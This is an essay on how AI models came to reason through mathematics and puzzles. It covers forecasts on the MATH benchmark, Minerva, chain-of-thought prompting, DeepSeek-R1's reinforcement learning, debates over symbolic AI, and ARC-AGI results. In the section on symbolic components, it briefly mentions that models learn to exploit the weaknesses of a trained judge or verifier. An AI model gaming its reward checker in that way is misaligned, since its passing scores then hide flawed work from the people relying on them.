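In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the MATH dataset, commissioned a forecasting contest with cash prizes, in which 60 to 70 people predicted the best published scores on MATH and three other tests. Their combined forecast for MATH was 12.7% by 30 June 2022, 21% a year later and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the last figure surprisingly high. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

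Google announced a score of 50.3% on the day of the first deadline. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that this was well outside the range the forecasters had given a 90% probability. A group of experienced forecasters whom he had paid separately had considered 50% a fairly optimistic result even for 2026. The timing of Google's announcement was a coincidence. If the announcement had come a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high, because the best published score until then was still the original 6.9%.

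*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's Minerva. The researchers started from PaLM, Google's general language model, which came in three sizes, and trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens of web pages and scientific papers. They preserved the formulas, which ordinary web processing often removes. The prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, so the model wrote out its steps too.

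Minerva also used voting. It generated 64 or 256 solutions to each problem, depending on the model's size, and gave the most common final answer. This works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right, so wrong answers tend to split the vote. If a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no wrong answer comes up in more than 10%, the right one will usually win. If the model also makes the same mistake in 40% of attempts, voting makes things worse. Unlike Cobbe's method, voting needs no trained verifier.

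Lewkowycz and colleagues published enough results to separate most of the ingredients. These are percentages of correct answers on MATH:

| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical text | With mathematical text and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

Some MATH problems are on the web, so the researchers checked whether Minerva had memorised the answers. They took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved most confidently and found none of them in the mathematical web pages in the model's training data. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, and the model did about as well as before. However, in a sample that they checked by hand, bad reasoning had led to about 8% of the right answers overall and 30% at the hardest level.

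Their analysis of mistakes is also evidence about whether models lacked deliberation or understanding. They looked at 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved and the smallest model did not. The smallest model reasoned incorrectly on 82, miscalculated on 70, and misunderstood the question on only 22. Both models were fairly confident on these problems, so the proportions may differ for harder ones. Still, in most of the failures, the model had apparently understood the question and made its mistake while working through it.

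### Later scores on both tests

By June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, from a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Steinhardt guessed in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that about 11 points of the improvement over Minerva came from GPT-4's greater size and better training on more data, and about 8 from further training on correct step-by-step solutions that the model had written itself, with a small loss from having less specialised mathematical text. This is an informed guess, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, but it suggests a larger role for scale alone than Minerva's results do. Steinhardt's forecast, made after Minerva, was close to the actual score.

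The 2021 forecasters had expected a score of 52% on MATH by summer 2025, but the benchmark was nearly solved in September 2024. That month, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported 94.8% for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and 60.3% for GPT-4o, which had no such training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, scored 97.3% on a selection of 500 MATH problems, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

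Models reached high scores on GSM8K sooner. Minerva solved 78.5% of its problems without a calculator, and another method reached 82% in 2022. By 2023 GPT-4 solved 97% when it wrote its solutions as short programs for a computer to run. People disagreed about whether results obtained with the help of other software should count. In the comments on Steinhardt's second review, some objected that a program can solve certain competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which takes little insight. Others saw no reason to exclude a tool that a model could use well.

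*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison with the forecast of 10¹⁶ parameters. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million school math problems with solutions in Python, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. The model solved 68.2% of GSM8K on its own. When a verifier of the same size chose among 48 candidate solutions, the score rose to 81.5%, above GPT-3.5's 77.4%. Together, the model and verifier had 2.6 billion parameters, about one four-millionth of the number forecast.

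Both tests had been public for years by then, and later models may have seen some of the problems during training. Memorised solutions to these tests cannot explain the models' results in new competitions. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* estimated that a top human needs about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K problem, 1 minute for a MATH problem and 100 minutes for an International Mathematical Olympiad problem. OpenAI's experimental model performed at gold medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems, and several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026, as *Hurtling through 2026* reports.

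### Were the forecasts wrong?

Both extrapolations assumed that only the size of the model would change. Hendrycks and colleagues made this explicit with the condition "if trends continue", and Minerva's results allow a fair test of their claim as they meant it. PaLM without the extra mathematical text or voting scored 8.8% at 540 billion parameters, three times the size of GPT-3. A straight line through its smallest and largest versions reaches 40% at about 10¹⁹ parameters, which is far below 10³⁵ but no more practical. So the claim that size alone would not get a model to 40% any time soon held up well, even though PaLM was allowed to write out its steps.

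The forecast was a terrible guide to how soon models would solve the problems. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva, about a third the size of GPT-3, passed 40% with voting. GPT-3 was therefore already large enough when it came out in 2020, ten months before the MATH paper, but it needed the right training and a better way of using it.

Minerva needed the "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" that Hendrycks and colleagues had called for only in a fairly weak sense. They had already found that training on mathematical text could help as much as a 130-fold increase in model size, and they had tried using written solutions. Cobbe and colleagues had shown that written steps could help a larger model, that generating many solutions improved results, and that voting could help to choose among them. Most of Minerva's method was in these two papers by October 2021. The forecasters in Steinhardt's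 contest could have allowed for this, because researchers had tried only a few simple methods on MATH when the contest began. One commenter on his first review pointed out that scores on another language test had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

The ingredients also made one another more effective, which was harder to foresee. Mathematical text and voting together added 24 points to the smallest PaLM's score and more than 41 to the largest's. The smallest model with both scored 25.4%, well above the largest with neither (8.8%) but only half the score of the largest with both. Someone who tested written steps only on GPT-2, or size without mathematical text, would have underestimated how much each could help.

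Supporters of scaling could reasonably claim part of the credit. Kaplan and colleagues assumed in their scaling law that larger models would have plenty of training data, and mathematical web pages count as more data. On this view, scaling raised the MATH score from 6.9% to 33.6%, and only the 17 points gained after that came from generating many answers and choosing the most common one. But the same results weaken the case that general web text and more parameters would be enough, because the largest PaLM had both and still failed more than 90% of the problems.

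Later small models provide the strongest evidence that size was not the main obstacle. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists a score of 90.6% on MATH for a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. The GPT-2 that had scored 6.9% was a transformer of the same size. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model, because it learned from solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and so depended on someone having built a large model first.

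## Did deliberation need a new architecture or symbols?

Minerva wrote out its steps because its prompt contained four worked solutions. Google researchers had described this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, five months earlier. It adds the reasoning between each example question and its answer, which an ordinary prompt leaves out. In an example from the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The worked solution adds the 6 new balls to his original 5 before giving the answer, 11.

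*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that PaLM beat the best earlier score on GSM8K when its prompt included eight chain-of-thought examples. Cobbe and colleagues had set the earlier record of 55% by training GPT-3 further and adding a verifier. PaLM was also much larger than GPT-3, so the prompt doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the researchers didn't have to change any of PaLM's parameters.

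A prompt can get a model to write out steps, but it doesn't train the model to write better ones. Nye and colleagues suggested in 2021 that models might learn to use a scratchpad if they were rewarded for correct answers. Companies trained the first reasoning models in much the same way.

### Rewarding correct answers

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024 and tested it on the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 problems, GPT-4o scored 9% or 12% (the announcement contains both figures), and o1 scored 74%. When o1 wrote 64 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, it scored 83%. Its scores rose with more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI disclosed very little about the training.

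The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed much more in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without human solutions to imitate. The training repeats a loop:

1. The current model receives a question with a known answer and writes 16 solutions.
2. A program checks each final answer. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. The model also gets a reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer.
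3. The program compares each solution's reward with the average of the 16.
4. Training makes the tokens of the better solutions more likely and those of the worse ones less likely, within limits on how far the model can change at once.
5. The improved model moves on to new questions.

The comparison in step 3 uses the formula

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

where rᵢ is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right solution then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every solution gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. The program never looks at the individual steps, so a lucky mistake that leads to the right answer earns the same reward as good reasoning.

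R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (in the paper's revised version), or 86.7% with voting. The solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. When the researchers doubled the maximum length late in training, both the score and the length jumped. R1-Zero also began to write "wait" more often before going back over its work.

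R1-Zero had some awkward tendencies, such as mixing English and Chinese in a single solution. DeepSeek therefore gave the main model, R1, extra training that made its reasoning easier to read and improved its other skills. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly above R1-Zero's score.

R1-Zero is close to an ideal test of whether deliberation needed a new architecture. The network that scored 15.6% and the one that scored 77.9% had the same architecture and differed only in their parameter values.

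### How much of Bengio's design did the network contain?

The design did include attention, the central component of Bengio's plan. Long written reasoning relies on it heavily, because a model writing its 5,000th token may have to use a result from its 300th. Bengio was right that attention mattered, but GPT-2 already had it, so the models of 2019 were missing something else.

DeepSeek's network also has many sub-networks that resemble Bengio's modules. It sends each token through only a few of them, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. But these sub-networks mainly save computation, and unlike the modules in RIMs, they have no memory of their own. The base model already had them and still failed most AIME problems.

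The training did not require a sparse factor graph or separate causal mechanisms. The network may have learned something similar anyway, but a score on a maths test can't show whether it did.

The sequence of thoughts in *The Consciousness Prior* fared better than one might expect. In Bengio's equations, a partly random process selects a small conscious state from a very large unconscious one, and that state influences the next selection. A reasoning model similarly computes millions of internal values, picks one token partly at random, and continues from there. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each choice carries at most 17 bits of information, which is a narrow bottleneck. The resemblance is only partial, because attention also gives the model access to the internal values it computed for earlier tokens.

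Bengio treated o1 as a real advance in deliberation. In *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, a Financial Times article, Bengio (2024) again described traditional neural networks as System 1, but called o1 a form of AI "with internal deliberation" and thought researchers might be close to human-level reasoning. He attributed the progress to very long chains of thought and the training and computing power spent on them. He mentioned none of the architectural changes he had proposed in 2019. He still considered the problem unsolved because o1 struggled with complex plans.

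Bengio kept the distinction between System 1 and System 2 in his later work but used it for another purpose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea further and still compared a single run through a network to System 1, which it called "fast and intuitive, but potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution".

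Their System 2 is a trained component called the Explainer, which proposes statements that might help to answer a question. Another network, the Predictor, estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages over the possibilities. For example, suppose the question is whether a conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a proof sketch. If the sketch has an 80% chance of being sound, and the conjecture has a 95% chance of being true if the sketch is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't, the estimated probability that the conjecture is true is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82%.

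Bengio and colleagues compared the Explainer's proposals to chains of thought made of statements that the Predictor can judge true or false. This keeps something of Bengio's older idea that a thought should be a short, checkable claim. The paper gives requirements and proofs but no results from a trained system, so it is no evidence that the method reasons better than o1. In 2019 Bengio was building new kinds of network, but in April 2026 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this design changes only the training objective and how the data are processed.

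### What counts as a symbolic component?

DeepSeek-R1 could not use a calculator or a search engine, so no symbolic program helped it while it worked on a problem. Programs did help in training, by marking the answers. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network for this because a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a trained judge. Cobbe and colleagues had seen long searches exploit their verifier in much the same way. Conventional software was therefore important to the method, but it only checked whether answers were right and did not show the model how to find them.

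The mathematical olympiads show a similar shift. In 2024, two specialised theorem-proving systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, earned 28 points out of 42, a silver medal score. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think worked entirely in ordinary language and earned 35, enough for gold, according to *When machines do math* in The Indian Express.

Marcus drew the opposite conclusion from the same period. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that AI companies had started to use symbols without admitting it. He counted four things as symbolic:

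- code interpreters, which run the programs that a model writes
- search through possible solutions
- procedures that generate several answers and combine them
- training data produced by systems of rules

By this standard, GPT-2 was a pure neural network, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was not when it ran Python code. Chollet agreed that a model using a code interpreter was a hybrid, and said that AlphaGo was one too.

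Marcus's best evidence is that models do better with tools. xAI's published results for Grok 4 showed diminishing returns from computing power on a very hard exam, and a large improvement when the model could use tools. Researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models without code broke down on the eight-ring Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. Another group got much better results by letting models write code.

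This is to be expected because errors accumulate. Eight rings take at least 255 moves, so a model that gets 99% of moves right would finish without a mistake only 8% of the time. A short program makes no mistakes. But a person would also want a program, or at least pencil and paper, for 255 moves, so the result does not show that the models cannot deliberate.

Marcus found further support in robotics. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, published in April 2026, he described a Tufts University study in which a hybrid with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the same puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. On a four-block version that the systems had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems always failed. Symbols clearly helped on this task, which has a few exact rules. But Marcus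 acknowledged that the researchers had built the hybrid for that purpose, and he wanted a general system that could work out what each problem requires.

The most prominent case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its source code leaked in March 2026, and Marcus (2026), in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, called it "massive vindication", citing his debate with Bengio. He pointed to a 3,167-line file made up largely of conventional if-then rules. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reported that the whole program had more than 500,000 lines and that researchers in Abu Dhabi and London had classed 98.4% of it as infrastructure around a simple loop. In the loop, the model outputs a request, the program carries it out, and the model continues.

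Lines of code are a poor guide to where the reasoning happens, however, because they don't include the model's parameters. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, explained that the program manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. The model now supplies the specialist knowledge that people wrote into the rules of expert systems in the 1980s. Until 2025, the columnist's team also wrote rules for each case, because a model left to run for ten steps on its own strayed from the task.

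Opponents of hybrids usually have something narrower in mind. Bengio had objected to rules that people write by hand. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature that adding a "symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", in an article on the website of Scientific American. On this view, a component is symbolic in the objectionable sense only if people have put their own knowledge of how to solve the problem into it. The two definitions sort the components differently:

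| Component | Marcus's definition | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning steps | Not on his list | No |
| Several attempts followed by a vote | Yes | No |
| Python interpreter | Yes | No, if the model writes the programs |
| Claude Code's rules for running tools | Yes | Mostly not |
| Proof checker | Yes | Only the rules of logic |
| Handwritten axioms about containers | Yes | Yes |

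Marcus's definition is consistent with what he wrote in 2020, when he called AlphaGo a hybrid. Hinton's old complaint about "people putting programs inside" also fits a code interpreter rather well. But if the definition includes voting, the hybrid view is hard to refute. Even GPT-2 needed a simple program to pick each token from its probabilities, and it isn't obvious why that program wouldn't be symbolic if one that counts votes is.

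Without symbolic tools, R1 still solved about 80% of AIME problems, so it did not need symbols to deliberate. But symbols still mattered for reliability, which Marcus had always cared about more. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help and written as 17 million lines of code. No person could read it all, but mathematicians can trust it because Lean, a conventional proof-checking program, accepted it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A neural network that was usually right could not have checked the proof as reliably.

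Marcus also considers hybrids only the first of his four steps, and he wrote in April that the other three were still to come. So even by his own account, the success of Claude Code confirms the least specific part of his programme.

### Size and written steps

The training loop depends on a base model that already solves some problems. If a model solves one problem in a thousand, only 1.6% of its groups of 16 solutions will contain a correct one, and it learns almost nothing from the rest. This is probably why such training did not seem to work before 2023. DeepSeek's base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Sutskever and Gwern were right that predicting text at scale would teach a model much of what it needs for reasoning.

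But the base model scored only 15.6%, and the company closed the large remaining gap by changing the training rather than the model's size. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, has a broader version of the scaling view, dating from 2017, that clever methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training. Reinforcement learning fits this view, since o1 improved steadily as OpenAI put more computing power into it. It fits less well with the 2020 argument that next-word prediction and better prompts would be enough.

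The people who wanted to build slow reasoning out of fast judgements came closest to being right. Reasoning models work on a long scratchpad, as Nye's models did. Their training adds automatic checking like GPT-f's, although GPT-f's checker examined every step. They also learned by imitating the successful results of their own slower work, as in Christiano's loop, if 16 attempts and a checker count as the slow process.

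Ought and Christiano were wrong about the division of labour, though. They expected a person or program to split a question into parts and separate copies of a network to answer them. In R1, one network writes a single long text and can refer back to any of it. R1-Zero learned how to split up a problem and when to check a result without being taught either, because solutions that did these things were more often right.

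### Did reinforcement learning add reasoning or draw it out?

All this assumes that R1-Zero acquired something in training that the base model did not have. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubted this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try was right, a measure called pass@k for k tries. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%). If it fails every time, it probably can't solve the problem.

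They trained a base model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, on competition maths and tested it on other problems from the same collection. The table shows the percentage it solved:

| Rounds of training | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single try, but it slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models that other groups had trained, in programming, and in geometry problems with pictures. With up to 1,024 tries at each of the 30 AIME problems of 2024, a base model solved 23, and its trained version solved only 19 of those 23 and no others. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to use reasoning they were already capable of, and had slightly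 narrowed the range of problems they could solve. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model did enable models to solve problems that the base model could not.

This systematically applies Gwern's rule that one good sample proves an ability. It has the same weakness, because some good samples are luck. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 numbers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that looked easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones. Most of these had at least one valid solution. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

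Still, one of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all of four things. The model gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible, and starts again. On its last attempt it adds four figures to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, and then gets 805 where it should have 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. If the researchers' other checks were as lenient, the base models' scores with many tries are somewhat too high. The solution strongly supports one of their claims, though, because a model without any reinforcement learning rejected an absurd result and tried another approach, the behaviour that DeepSeek highlighted in R1-Zero.

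A bigger reservation is the study's scale. The model in the table wrote about 460,000 solutions during its training, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total, and most of the models in the study had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond its base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) claims in its title that training with a curriculum, usually a progression from easier to harder problems, can do so. The order might matter because a model that always fails on a hard problem may start to solve it after learning from easier ones.

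The distinction between adding an ability and drawing out an existing one also becomes less clear for long problems. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will succeed about once in 38,000 tries, so 256 tries will almost always fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model will succeed on 37% of tries. Training would then have made a practically unsolvable problem solvable without adding any new kind of step.

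DeepSeek's results suggest that the base model already had much of the ability. An early version of R1, trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, scored 59.0% on the AIME. That is too few examples to teach a model much mathematics, so they must mostly have shown it how to use what it had already learned. Guo and colleagues wrote that base models have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out.

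If that is right, the base models of 2024 could already reason in steps, but they did so unreliably and often not at all. GPT-3 may not have had the same hidden ability in 2020, because the newer models were trained on far more mathematics. The training data for DeepSeek's model also included many answers written by OpenAI's models and posted on ordinary web pages, so it had probably learned partly from systems that already wrote out their reasoning. And an ability that appears once in 256 tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which try is right. Reinforcement learning made good solutions common enough to rely on, at least for problems whose answers a program can check.

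## What deliberation was expected to unlock, and what it did

The researchers who called for deliberation in 2019 and 2020 hoped that machines able to think slowly would cope with new situations, learn from a few examples, understand causes and stop making stupid mistakes, as well as solve problems whose answers a program can check.

### The promised benefits

Bengio promised the most. In the slides for his December 2019 keynote, he listed what deep learning still lacked for human-level AI, starting with generalisation to new situations and including causality and better models of the world. He argued that a learner with the right concepts would need only a few observations to adapt when something changed. Goyal and Bengio later made it a goal for a learner to do well on a completely new task, immediately or after a few examples.

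Marcus mainly wanted reliability. In February 2020 he called the intelligence of existing systems "pointillistic", meaning that they got many cases right and then failed unpredictably on similar-looking ones. One system recognised school buses in general but not one lying on its side on a snowy road. He did not expect reasoning alone to fix this. He wrote that reasoning was "not necessarily the bottleneck", and that the harder problem might be getting the right information to the reasoner when it needed it.

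Booch and colleagues made the most cautious promise. They wrote in October 2020 that if researchers understood where human adaptability, common sense and causal reasoning come from, "we may obtain similar capabilities" in machines. They also hoped for systems that could explain their decisions. But they counted common sense as part of System 1, so by their own account a machine could gain a System 2 and still lack common sense.

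Kahneman was the most sceptical. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2020 that "reasoning by itself doesn't get you much". He was comparing early AI, which had modelled reasoning with moderate success, with deep learning, which had achieved far more without it. But he expected deep learning to remain limited until it could represent causes and meaning.

None of them gave a target score or a deadline. Marcus came closest to giving a date, writing that work on reasoning and cognitive models would probably occupy much of the next decade. Booch and colleagues listed the choice of metrics among their open questions. The last column of this table therefore lists a reasonable test for each benefit, not one that its author proposed.

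| Benefit | Who promised it | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to new situations | Bengio, 2019 | Solving problems unlike those in the training data |
| Learning from few examples | Bengio, 2019 | Working out a new rule from a handful of cases |
| Causal understanding | Bengio, 2019; Booch and colleagues, 2020 | Predicting what actions will do in an unfamiliar environment |
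| Adaptability and common sense | Booch and colleagues, 2020 | Carrying skills over to a new setting without basic mistakes |
| Explanation | Booch and colleagues, 2020 | Giving reasons that a person can follow and check |
| Reliability | Marcus, 2020 | Being right every time, including when details change |

### New puzzles from a few examples

Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he introduced in 2019, test the first two benefits together. The solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the second grid of every pair might be a mirror image of the first. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some puzzles private so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

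GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. On 5 December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues) described the test as still "unbeaten" after five years, although a contest had raised the best score on the private puzzles from 33% to 55.5% that year. OpenAI's o1 had reached at most 32%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. On 20 December, an early version of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

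Chollet called this a "step-function increase" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the tests. He thought of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs picked up from text. Given a prompt, it fetches the program that fits best and applies it. This can work very well on familiar tasks, but a new puzzle may need a combination of programs that nobody has written down. Chollet believed that o3 could find such combinations by searching through possible chains of thought, each of which is in effect a program in ordinary language. Such a search would be similar to the program search he had recommended years earlier.

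Chollet concluded that "architecture is everything", because training a larger GPT-4 on more data could not have produced o3's scores. His claim about scale is well supported, since four years of larger models had added only five points. His claim about architecture is more doubtful, and is right only if the word covers the training and the search as well as the network. Chollet admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked, and he thought such systems depended on examples of reasoning labelled by experts. A month later DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which had learned to reason without such examples and without any change to its network.

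The jump may also be partly due to training, because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The puzzles also did not strictly require a reasoning model, since a large collection of cheap contest programs could by then score 81% when combined. In its best run, o3 produced about 57 million tokens per puzzle, at an estimated cost of $4,560, whereas ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one.

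Chollet did not think o3 had reached human-level intelligence, since it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He guessed that it might score under 30% on a second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on which a smart person would score over 95%. The released o3, a different version from the one he had tested, scored 3% on that set in May 2025.

Models then improved quickly on the second set too. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest reached 24%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November. The contest's 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

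On these puzzles, machines have achieved what Bengio hoped for. The result is limited, because developers have known the format since 2019 and can make as many practice puzzles as they like. The models had also learned from an enormous amount of text before they saw the few examples in each puzzle, so the result doesn't show that they learn as efficiently as children do. It does fit Bengio's narrower claim that a learner with suitable knowledge can adapt to a change after a few observations.

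It is less clear how much of the success on ARC depends on deliberation in words. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a network trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, more than ten times o3's score. The network has 76 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

### Working out the rules of a game

In 2020 Marcus described a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout at a superhuman level but did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. He thought that people cope with such a change by using an internal model of the game, and that a network without one would have to learn again. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a much harder version of this test, made up of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what each action does by trying it, guess the goal and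 plan how to reach it.

The scoring rewards efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. ARC Prize planned to stop models at about that many actions, so a total below 1% means that the model failed most levels, not that it finished them slowly.

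Every leading model scored below 1% in March, although people could solve all the games. The table shows later scores. In the standard setup, a model can keep little more than notes from one move to the next. The last column gives scores for setups in which the model keeps its earlier reasoning and summarises what no longer fits in its context window.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup (%) | Retaining its reasoning (%) |
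|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

ARC Prize studied the models' early failures by reading their written reasoning in 160 games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which the player copies a picture by tipping paint from a bucket. By its sixth step, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered that one action turned the bucket and another poured the paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan to turn the bucket and then pour. Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 thought one game might be Breakout, but the game was about combinations of keys.

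Opus 4.7 clearly deliberated, and it correctly identified what two of its actions caused, but it lacked a model of how the game worked as a whole. This supports Marcus's view that reasoning was not necessarily the bottleneck, and Kahneman's view that causality was a separate problem.

By September, however, GPT-6 Astra was turning unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and had invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. Astra's rules closely resemble the cognitive models Marcus had wanted, but no engineer had designed their format or supplied a separate program to reason with them. A model has to work out causes to predict what an action will do in a game it has never seen, and Astra did this extremely well. But the games are small and closed, and a player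 can repeat an experiment at will, which economists and doctors often can't do when they want to know what caused something.

The last column also matters for the argument about deliberation, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the setup discarded its reasoning after every action and 38.3% when the model could keep it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Keeping the reasoning raised the score about fivefold. Evans and Stanovich had defined Type 2 processes by their use of working memory, and a model that has to reconstruct its plan before each move has very little working memory. Chollet accepted such settings as fair as long as nobody had designed them for the test and all customers could use them.

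Some doubted that the gains carried over to other tasks. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the model could have been trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the result with the model's score on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically level with two rivals, and its improvement over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Marcus's word "pointillistic" still describes this uneven performance rather well.

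### Unfamiliar rooms

Bengio's own example of a new situation was a physical one, an unfamiliar town. In the closest recent test, described in Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, language models control a simulated humanoid robot. A model gets five practice runs at a task, during which it can develop a strategy and save instructions for itself. It must then do the task in scenes with different layouts and lighting by writing programs that move the robot.

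GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of nine models in November 2026, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded in every attempt at walking around packages in a warehouse and at tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. If each of the ten tasks had ten attempts, it completed only about a third of its attempts at the other six. None of the nine models got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total.

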